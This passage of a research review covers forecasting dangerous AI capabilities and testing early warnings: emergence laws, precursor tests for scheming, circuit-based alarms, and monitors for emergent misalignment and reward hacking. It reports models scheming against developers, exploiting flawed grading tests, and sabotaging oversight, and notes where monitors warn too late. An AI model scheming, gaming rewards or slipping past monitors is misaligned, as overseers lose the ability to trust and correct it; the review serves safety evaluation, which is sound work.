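Suppose the best available model has a loss of 1.94 nats. It beats chance after fine-tuning on 200 examples, but it should still score at chance with the five-example prompt until its loss falls by another 0.12 nats. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.06 nats, the developer can expect the ability to appear with about four times as much compute.

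Nobody observes the thresholds directly, so the team fitted *A*, *B*, *k*, α and *C* together to all the test scores, giving more weight to small values of *D* because they are closest to the few-shot case. An optional term allows for a higher floor after fine-tuning, since a model can learn which answer is most common. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, always giving the most common answer scores 2.6%.

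To estimate uncertainty, the team drew 100,000 sets of parameters at random, favoring those that fit the scores well, and calculated the few-shot threshold for each. The forecast's interval covers the middle 90% of these thresholds. The sampling was unstable until the team adjusted a setting that controls how heavily a poor fit counts against a set of parameters, so the width of the interval depends partly on that choice.

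Changing the prompt could not replace fine-tuning. The MMLU threshold barely moved when the team removed the worked examples, or when they trained a short string of artificial tokens to put before the question. A very small update to the weights, using a method called LoRA, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. The team does not know why. The forecast only requires that fine-tuning shift the threshold in a regular way, whether it uncovers an ability or teaches it.

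### Four tasks with known answers

The team tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and found the actual thresholds using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models as well. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). MMLU alone required 78 fine-tuned models, from six checkpoints and 13 training sets.

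| Task | Forecast threshold | Actual threshold | 90% interval | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |

All four errors are at most 0.064 nats, below the team's success criterion of 0.1 nats. That criterion is generous, because a forecast could miss by more than the whole lead on two of the tasks and still count as a success. For comparison, Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ by 0.1 nats and, because they were trained on the same number of tokens, by a factor of about 2.6 in compute.

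On CoLA, the ability appeared at a higher loss than forecast, meaning in a weaker model. If the ability were dangerous, the warning would have come late. The errors on the other three tasks were in the safer direction. The intervals were too narrow and missed the actual threshold on MMLU and CoLA. If they were accurate and independent, two or more misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the best estimate falls just outside its interval.

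To measure the lead, the team repeated the forecast with the latest checkpoints removed. They then compared the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with that of the first model past the threshold. For MMLU, the two figures were about 10²² and 5 × 10²² FLOPs. Measuring the lead this way requires knowing afterwards which forecasts were right. With the last two of six MMLU checkpoints removed, the error was 0.08 nats, but removing one more raised it to 0.66. On GSM8K, a failed forecast fell between two successful ones.

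### Where the forecast breaks down

Modest changes to the data could make a forecast much less accurate. Without the two smallest amounts of fine-tuning data, the error on CoLA rose from 0.06 to 0.63 nats. For CommonsenseQA, the team drew two random samples of examples at each size. The error was 0.04 nats using only one set of samples and 1.56 using only the other.

A bad forecast can also look precise. When the team removed only the last CommonsenseQA checkpoint, the forecast threshold was off by 0.99 nats, and 95% of the sampled thresholds were off by at least 0.86 nats. If an error this large put the threshold above the current models' losses, an evaluator would notice, because those models still score at chance. An equally large error in the other direction would make the ability seem far away, which might reassure a developer. Refitting without each checkpoint and each sample in turn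 would show whether the forecast depends on any one of them.

Larger models were already known to beat chance on all four tasks, so the experiment measures errors in timing but not false alarms. False alarms could occur because the fitted curve gives a few-shot threshold for any task that fine-tuning improves, including one that larger models might never learn from ordinary pretraining.

The lead is also short compared with the jumps in compute between models. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so a forecast with a fourfold lead could have missed an ability that appeared between them. If a developer's largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the leads in the table equal about six months to a year. A fourfold lead might be more useful within a single run, where a developer could make a forecast a quarter of the way through training and decide whether to continue.

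Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI was forecasting an ability that smaller models already showed.

### An unverified forecast for LLaMA 2

The team also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The team fine-tuned all three models on different amounts of APPS data and forecast a threshold about 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss.

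To convert this to a model size, the team fitted a curve relating loss to parameter count in the LLaMA 2 family. The estimated threshold was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Estimating uncertainty by resampling the test results instead widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

Nobody has checked this forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size. Llama 3.1 405B falls within the range, but Meta trained it on different data and much more of it. The central estimate is 4.6 times the size of the largest model used, slightly beyond the longest lead in the earlier tests. The fit also relied on three models instead of six to nine checkpoints.

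Converting a loss into a model size adds another source of error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and found that the relationship between size and loss depended heavily on training settings such as the learning rate. They could not see a reliable trend when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they could predict the larger models' losses accurately. They still warn that small errors compound when a developer extrapolates.

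### When equal loss does not mean equal ability

The emergence law assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities. Snell and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other architectures or for models trained on another model's outputs (distillation).

Later work suggests that differences in architecture are a smaller problem than differences in pretraining data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on correct answers to test questions in more than 6,000 checkpoints. Switching from Llama to Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly changed the relationship between the two losses, but switching the pretraining data changed it substantially. The study measured loss instead of accuracy and did not fine-tune the models, so emergence thresholds might still differ between architectures.

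A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on a different mixture of text, also shows the effect of pretraining data. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both series on the same web pages. The original models began to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.23, and the second series at 2.32. This difference of 0.09 nats is almost as large as the forecast error the team accepts. A developer who changes the training data between generations should therefore repeat the whole procedure with checkpoints trained on the new data.

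The forecasts, based only on 3-billion-parameter models, correctly predicted that the second series would rise above chance first. Developers might use the same method to check whether filtering the training data delays a dangerous ability.

Even within one training run, a lower loss does not always mean better results after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint before fine-tuning, but 2% to 3% worse on several tests afterwards. They did not find this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OpenLLaMA checkpoints had also trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B. But for small models with very long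 training, the effect could distort the scores used to fit the law.

A forecast threshold may also apply only to the version of the test used to fit it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer options and differed in other details.

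Random differences between training runs also limit forecasting. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned to do it. Larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low until it suddenly jumped.

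*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found a similar split on MMLU. The researchers reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they did not give valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. All the copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or higher. The OpenLLaMA series that Snell and colleagues tested had only one run of each size, so they could not tell how much the actual threshold would vary between runs. A developer might account for this variation by estimating the probability that a run of a given size will succeed.

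### Training data for dangerous tasks

The method needs many examples of the task. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on MMLU's 14,042 test questions and scored the models on a separate validation set. Their smallest sample was one-sixteenth of those questions, or about 880. A sample of that size would leave fewer than 400 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions for testing. Small rises above chance are hard to detect with so few questions, and the fit depends on detecting when they begin.

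An agent carrying out a cyberattack has to combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for one task may be less effective for complex tasks like this. Training examples would also be harder to collect, because each one might be a long series of actions. If the fine-tuning worked, it would produce a more dangerous model, which the evaluator would have to keep secure.

Fine-tuned performance can also be worth forecasting in itself. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, attackers can fine-tune it too, so the threshold after fine-tuning may matter more than the few-shot threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that trends in fine-tuned performance may be the better guide for some purposes, including safety. The Pythia models they tested all scored at chance on MMLU before fine-tuning, but afterwards followed much the same trend with compute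 as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Forecasts of fine-tuned performance can use models that already score above chance after fine-tuning, so they don't require extrapolating back to performance with only a handful of examples.

### Forecasts that need no fine-tuning

Forecasts can be made more cheaply from public benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few combined scores can summarise most of the results. Three such scores, found using principal component analysis, accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

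If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's three combined scores, its accuracy *a* on a new task follows

log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) ≈ β₀ + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃.

Within a model family, the combined scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but the formula for the new task is the same for all of them. Researchers can therefore fit it to many more models than one developer could train, including closed models whose training compute is secret.

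Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and tested it on the other 30. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, it predicted the rise much better than training compute did. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that they predicted the performance of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 405B. In another test, the method predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models.

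Most of these forecasts had an easier starting point than those of Snell and colleagues, because some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance. On two arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models were nearly perfect that the team had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value to make the test meaningful. If every model scores at chance, we cannot tell from the data which combined scores matter for the task. Sampling many times, as Hu and colleagues did, might reveal small differences between models that could be fitted, but only on tasks where the chance score is near zero. The formula would also need adjusting for a four-option exam, where guessing scores 25% on average, because the version Ruan and colleagues fitted allows a floor of at most 20%.

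Benchmark correlations may be especially misleading for dangerous abilities. A model can do well on public tests of science and programming even if its developer removed hazardous biology from the training data. A formula fitted to unfiltered models would then predict too high a score on hazardous biology. Extra training on hazardous material could cause the opposite error by raising the dangerous ability without much effect on the public scores.

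*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead tracks a mechanism inside small transformers that is known to develop before a particular ability. Across 80 training runs, the ability appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as this signal, so a signal at step 10,000 would put the ability at about step 11,900. That is a much shorter lead than fine-tuning gave. The forecast intervals contained the actual time in 39 of 40 cases.

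Unlike the fine-tuning study, this paper also counted false alarms. It found none in 33 controls, but by the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. A simpler version of the signal failed in all ten controls where the mechanism was useful to the model for other reasons. The method requires knowing in advance which mechanism precedes the ability, and the paper does not show that the method works on frontier models.

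## How often do early signals miss or raise false alarms?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that arguments that an AI system is safe often assume evaluators will see simpler abilities before dangerous ones. Precursor tests rely on this assumption, since each one measures a simpler ability and a high score serves as the alarm for the dangerous one.

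An early signal is useful only if it usually appears before the ability and seldom appears when the ability doesn't follow. Few studies have compared early signals with what happened later, and most of those concern harmless abilities or unwanted behavior, not the knowledge needed for an attack.

### Precursor tests for scheming

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, built precursor tests for scheming in May 2024. A scheming model pursues its own goals by deceiving its developers or users. The precursor tests measured whether a model could reason about itself and keep track of what someone else knows. Apollo based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. In December 2024, Apollo released tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests.

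The team ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model got. At each difficulty level, the team tried ten alarm thresholds on the precursor score and ten danger thresholds on the scheming score, for 100 pairs. A model that passes the danger threshold without reaching the alarm threshold counts as a miss. A model that reaches only the alarm threshold counts as a false alarm.

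Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the danger threshold was very high, such as 85%. Misses were common at more useful settings, and precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions improved prediction somewhat, while the hard ones made no difference or were misleading. Apollo judged the tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

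Even this comparison gives the precursor tests an advantage. With 100 pairs of thresholds and only 22 models, some pairs will look good by luck, and a developer would have had to choose a pair in advance. The same models also took both sets of tests, so the study cannot show how much advance warning an alarm would have given.

The hard precursor tests failed partly because they gave no hints and often required one unexpected insight. Even very capable models missed it and scored zero. Evaluators can't tell from a zero whether a model lacks one insight or the whole skill, so these tests had the same floor problem precursor tests are supposed to solve. Hints remove that obstacle, which may be why the easy versions predicted better.

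The scheming tests measured both capability and propensity, a model's tendency to use an ability it has, so a model that could scheme but did not would count as a false alarm. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure of general ability. The correlation was only 0.41 for scheming scores, as one would expect if propensity affected them.

Apollo Research advises evaluators to measure the dangerous ability directly where they can. That removes any doubt about whether a precursor matches the dangerous ability, but a direct test gives no warning while every model scores zero. Evaluators would still need repeated sampling or partial credit to detect progress at that stage.

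Precursor tests may work better for other skills. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built short artificial tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench's software repair tasks. But general ability could raise both scores, and a correlation does not show that the precursor score rises first. The researchers' predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

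### An alarm based on an internal circuit

A precursor can also be a mechanism inside the model. Gunner Levi Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the source of the proportional forecasting rule in the previous section, studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If the name "Ada Quill" appears once and "Ada" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Quill".

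A transformer can do this with two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Quill" gets the mark "comes after Ada". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and predicts it. The induction head depends on these marks, so Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as the alarm.

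Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. They learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training it took to learn induction. The models triggered the alarm in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match.

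An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation, but it detected the jump only as it happened. Its median lead was just 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best loss threshold with hindsight. The two alarms would have looked equally good on rank correlation alone. The models also gradually got better at predicting repeated text before the jump, but when they improved was unrelated to when the jump came.

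The alarm provides less new information than its 975-step lead suggests, because a developer who had already trained several such models could predict before the next run that induction would appear between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrows that window from 1,750 steps to about 300.

Changes to the training settings can also make the expected lead wrong. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between the alarm and the ability's appearance by 2.27. A developer who still expected a lead of 975 steps would have been off by about 1,200 steps. Howe's proportional rule replaced the fixed lead for this reason.

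### Controls that can fool the alarm

To count false alarms, Howe trained ten models on the same language without repeated passages, so learning induction would not help them. None set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway, but the models did not need it because the next token in this language depended only on the current one.

Howe then designed a second language in which the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one. A previous-token head now helped with ordinary prediction, whether or not the model could learn induction. The head formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, giving a false alarm each time.

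A combined alarm fixed the problem by also requiring that the model had begun to predict repeated text better, measured at the same checkpoint. On its own, this second sign gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Howe specified the combined alarm before training the models, and it raised no false alarms in the ten controls for either language. Its median lead in the second language was 1,900 steps. Zero false alarms in ten controls is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 26% in each language.

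Howe's earlier experiments, on 466 runs of other small networks, show that suppressing false alarms can make early warnings less dependable. These networks memorise their training examples and only much later learn to handle new ones, a delay known as grokking. An alarm that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. That lead collapsed when Howe changed the training method, because the measurements that had suppressed false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler alarm kept a lead of at least 4,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms.

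Another alarm seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method rather than signs that the ability was approaching. In one collection of runs, no alarm could keep its false alarm rate below 5%, because the networks that never succeeded showed stronger signs of progress than those that later did.

Some evidence from ordinary language models suggests that the previous-token head forms before induction. In OLMo 2, the head had formed by 1 billion training tokens, when induction was still absent, and induction was present at 21 billion. But public models usually have only one training run per configuration, so researchers can't use them to test whether this early signal predicts differences between runs in when induction appears.

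The study has one author and covers one harmless ability with a known precursor, mostly in two-layer models. For most dangerous abilities, researchers know of no such precursor. Howe also notes that developers of leading models typically have a single training run at each scale and no comparable runs in which the ability is blocked.

### A signal that appears for every task

An alarm would be easier to apply if it did not depend on a known mechanism. Billa looked for such an alarm by measuring the effective number of dimensions that a model's activations use when it works on a task. This number fell sharply early in training and then recovered. On hard tasks such as multiplication, the fall always came before the model learned the task. On easy tasks, the model learned so fast that there was no gap to measure.

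In the clearest case from a larger model, Pythia-2.8B began to succeed at a logical deduction task about 49,000 training steps after the fall and recovery.

But the fall happened at about the same time for every task, within roughly the first 1,000 steps. It therefore comes before anything a model learns later, and would also occur for abilities the model never learns. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model went through the same fall and recovery on the logical deduction task, yet its accuracy peaked at 28% and later dropped to 4%. If the event to be predicted is reaching 50% accuracy, as in Billa's main experiments, this was a false alarm.

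Billa also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's activations, and the classifiers often succeeded before the model could produce the answer. But on some tasks they also did well when the model's weights were still random. In those cases the classifier had learned the task itself, so its success was not evidence of the model's ability.

### Detecting a failure and warning of it

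A monitor can identify failures almost perfectly but too late to prevent them. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. These failures occur within single outputs, so the lead time is measured in tokens and cannot be compared with lead times in training.

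Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the length limit reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models in the study. But this rule can't give advance warning, because the loop has already used up the remaining tokens when the response hits the limit.

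The team also trained classifiers to read the models' activations at each token. They set each alarm threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger it. The table compares how these classifiers did on new responses with alarms raised at random.

| Model | AUROC | First alarm came before the loop | Same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
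| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three AUROC values are close to 1, but the Mistral classifier usually raised an alarm after the loop had begun. On prompts from new sources, fewer than 1% of healthy responses triggered an alarm, but the share of alarms that came early fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The false alarm rate alone would not have revealed this decline.

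The same distinction matters during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The monitor tracks how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It uses these shifts to predict the share of misaligned answers and raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

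The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones in a test on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning datasets that Nghiem and colleagues had not used to build it. Its AUROC was 0.989. The model became misaligned in 24 of the 36 runs. The alarm came before the behavior in four of these, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. The team recommends the monitor as a lightweight way to decide which checkpoints need a full test.

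Scoring checkpoints separately also counts some early warnings as false alarms. All five safe checkpoints that the monitor flagged count as false positives in the 2.0% figure, but they came from runs that later became misaligned, so the flags would have given a developer early warning. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, though 12 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 22%.

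The team added a harder control by fine-tuning models on harmful and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the harmless answers shifted the activations 72% as far as training on the harmful ones. An alarm based only on the size of the shift could easily have flagged harmless models, but the full monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints. The monitor worked less well on new models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team recalibrated it with data from that model, and it still missed 16% afterwards.

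### When a false alarm may be an early one

Whether an alarm is false depends on how the event is defined, as well as on the cut-off. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. They tracked an internal feature they called "toxic persona", which responds to speech by morally questionable characters.

The feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data in models trained on health advice and at 75% in models trained on code. The alarm at 5% was false if it is taken to predict misalignment in the same model, but early if it is taken to predict misalignment in later models trained on a worse mixture. In the second case, the lead is a difference in data quality, so it doesn't show how much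 time the warning would give.

The feature was also more active in a model that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading to earn reward without doing the task properly. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which made the feature's activity look like a false alarm. But the activity was a sign of a different problem, since other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

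Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a similar ambiguity in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on programming problems with flawed automatic tests and regularly asked each model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how someone could exploit the tests. The combined score on these questions rose before sustained reward hacking began. When a checkpoint had a high score but little visible hacking, frequent hacking tended to follow later in training.

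When Beigi and colleagues switched to accurate tests, visible hacking fell but the score stayed high. Hacking quickly returned when they brought back the flawed tests. An evaluator who looked only at behavior under the accurate tests would have counted the high score as a false alarm, even though the models could still cheat.

### Forecasting reward hacking

The research group EleutherAI tried to predict from a model's first few checkpoints which kinds of reward hack it would learn. The team trained a copy of the model to cheat, then started the original model's reasoning with the opening words of the copy's. They counted how often this led to cheating and weighted each case by how likely the original model was to write that opening itself. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate the probability of events that are too rare to observe directly.

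At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate of cheating was about 100,000 times lower than the measured rate, partly because the early hacks seldom involved reasoning about cheating. The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints still separated the hacks that later exceeded a 10% rate from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.90 that rose to 1.00 with more checkpoints. The log-probability of example hacks did no better than guessing on the same cases.

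The perfect score is based on six positive cases and ten negative ones. Eight of the negatives came from models that the team had not trained to cheat, which made them easy to tell apart from the positives. The other two came from the model it had trained to cheat, and a random ordering would rank both below all six positives about 4% of the time. EleutherAI considers the task too easy to support firm conclusions.

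Before a training run begins, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026, *SimHack*) forecast when reward hacking will take over. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks. A high initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an early onset, so an alarm based on that rate alone could rank runs in the wrong order.

Their simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or something else for each training problem. It learns from real runs how the answers sampled at one step change these probabilities at the next. The team fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of training settings. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median from five actual runs with the same settings was off by 23.5%, because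 the onset varied widely from run to run.

Deng and colleagues score any run that never reaches the onset as if it did so at the last step. This is convenient for measuring timing errors but hides false alarms, because a forecast of hacking near the end of training would look almost correct even if hacking never took over. The forecasts also cover only loopholes the team already knew about and could detect.

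### Forecasting cyberattack skills

Back-tests that touch on dangerous capabilities mostly concern cybersecurity, and they forecast benchmark scores rather than the first rise above chance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used 38 models to compare six forecasting methods, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The chosen method predicts a model's user rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Its typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points.

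Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on Cybench, the set of security challenges described earlier. They predicted that in January 2026, agents with simple tools would score 55% and the best available set-ups would score 66%. The back-test covered general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it does not show how accurate the method is for cybersecurity. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more computing power to reason before answering.

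*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses another forecasting method, which predicts the abilities of new models about half a year ahead by having a judge compare records of how models behave on tasks. Its forecasts did fail in early 2025, because judges that predated reasoning models underestimated them. The cybersecurity back-test does not cover that period. It starts in late 2025 because too few earlier models had usable results. No published back-test seems to cover warnings for biological or chemical weapons skills.

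### Scoring a warning fairly

These studies suggest that evaluators testing an alarm should define the event it is meant to predict before seeing the results, using a fixed standard such as 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. Howe twice tried defining the event as reaching half of a run's own maximum score, and both times a few outliers distorted the result. Evaluators should also set the cut-off for false alarms in advance.

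The alarm threshold has to come from a separate set of runs. Howe picks the threshold that gives the earliest warning while raising false alarms in at most 5% of negative runs, and requires at least five negative runs in every set. Runs that stopped too early need a separate category, because the ability might have appeared with more training.

Evaluators should report an alarm's lead, meaning how long before the ability appears the alarm sounds, alongside misses and false alarms. An alarm that sounds at the first step of every run never misses and has the longest possible lead, but it also sounds in every negative control. Delaying the alarm until the ability appears can avoid all false alarms but gives no lead. Alarms that sound after the ability appears should count as having zero lead, because leaving them out would inflate the average.

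The evaluator should fix every setting before the final test, then test the alarm once on new runs. If the evaluator adjusts the alarm after seeing the results, the next test needs another set of new runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 negative runs with no false alarms, and showing the same for the miss rate takes 59 positive runs with no misses. Few developers could afford that many large runs, so most of the evidence will have to come from small models.

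For dangerous biology, filtered models like those described earlier could serve as the negative runs, as long as the filtering keeps general biology and laboratory methods. A model that had learned no biology would be too easy a control, like Howe's first language, because even an alarm that responds to any progress in biology would stay silent.

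## How should early signals be turned into a decision?

A developer who gets an alarm has to judge how likely it is to be true and then choose a response. That likelihood depends on both the signal's error rates and what share of the tested capabilities are about to appear.

Suppose a developer tests for 100 dangerous capabilities, and 10 of them will appear in the next model. The signal catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90. That makes 8 true alarms and 9 false ones. If π is the share of capabilities about to appear (the base rate), *s* the share of these that the signal catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is

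π*s*/(π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

In the example, 8 of the 17 alarms are correct, or 47%. With the same signal, 77% of alarms would be correct if 30 capabilities were about to appear, but only 14% if 2 were. The absence of an alarm is also evidence, though it doesn't prove safety. Of the 83 capabilities without an alarm, 2 will appear, so each has a 2.4% chance of appearing, down from 10%.

Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but a developer can estimate it from earlier model generations by counting how many abilities that scored at chance in one model rose clearly above chance in the next. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters as much. At 26%, the highest rate compatible with Howe's ten controls, the 8 true alarms would come with about 23 false ones.

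### Adding a second test

The usual remedy is to check each alarm with a second test. Suppose this test catches 90% of the capabilities that will appear and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the developer runs it only on the 17 flagged capabilities, about 7 true alarms and 0.5 false ones remain, so 94% of confirmed alarms are true. But detection falls from 80% to 72% (0.8 × 0.9), because a capability must trigger both tests.

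The table compares this rule with three others.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Times the second test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Both tests | 7.2 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Either test | 9.8 | 13 | 0.2 | 83 |
| Second test only | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 100 |

The second test alone misses fewer capabilities than the two tests in sequence, but running a weaker test first costs less. If experts must grade laboratory plans for the second test, a developer may be able to afford it for 17 capabilities but not for 100.

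The first test in such a sequence should be lax, since the second will remove most of its false alarms. If the developer lowers the first test's threshold until the test catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others, the second test has to run about 37 times instead of 17. Overall detection rises from 72% to 86%, and only about 1.4 false alarms remain after the second test.

### Errors that two tests share

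Multiplying the error rates is correct only if a false alarm on the first test makes one on the second no more likely. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both tests wrongly flag the same capability is

*f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

If the two tests' false alarms have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the example leaves 2.2 false alarms after both tests, compared with 0.45 if they are independent. In the worst case, the first test also wrongly flags every capability that the second wrongly flags, which leaves 4.5 false alarms.

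Tests that share questions are likely to share errors. If a model has learned to pick the longest option, its accuracy and its choice share on those questions will both rise, so one increase can't be used to confirm the other. A shared few-shot prompt can reveal the same method in both tests. Training data can also affect both tests, because a model that has seen one set of questions during training has often seen others from the same source.

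OpenAI dealt with the last problem when it tested Astra, a model released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This made leaked answers a less likely explanation for the high scores, although two tests of the same skill in the same format can still share other errors.

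It is hard to show directly that two tests err independently. If the two tests in the example do, they should both err on only 0.5% of negative controls, and confirming a rate that low would take about 600 controls without a joint error, by the rule of three. Choosing tests that would fail for different reasons is more practical. An above-chance score on multiple-choice questions could be checked with written answers, which offer no options to exploit, or with fine-tuning on facts unrelated to the test questions.

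### Setting a threshold from the costs

How sure a developer should be before acting depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the capability will appear, given the test results. Let *C*_M be the extra loss from failing to respond to a real capability, and *C*_F the cost of responding to one that never arrives. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*_M, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_F. Responding is therefore the better choice when

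*p* > *C*_F/(*C*_F + *C*_M).

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act on a probability of just over 1%.

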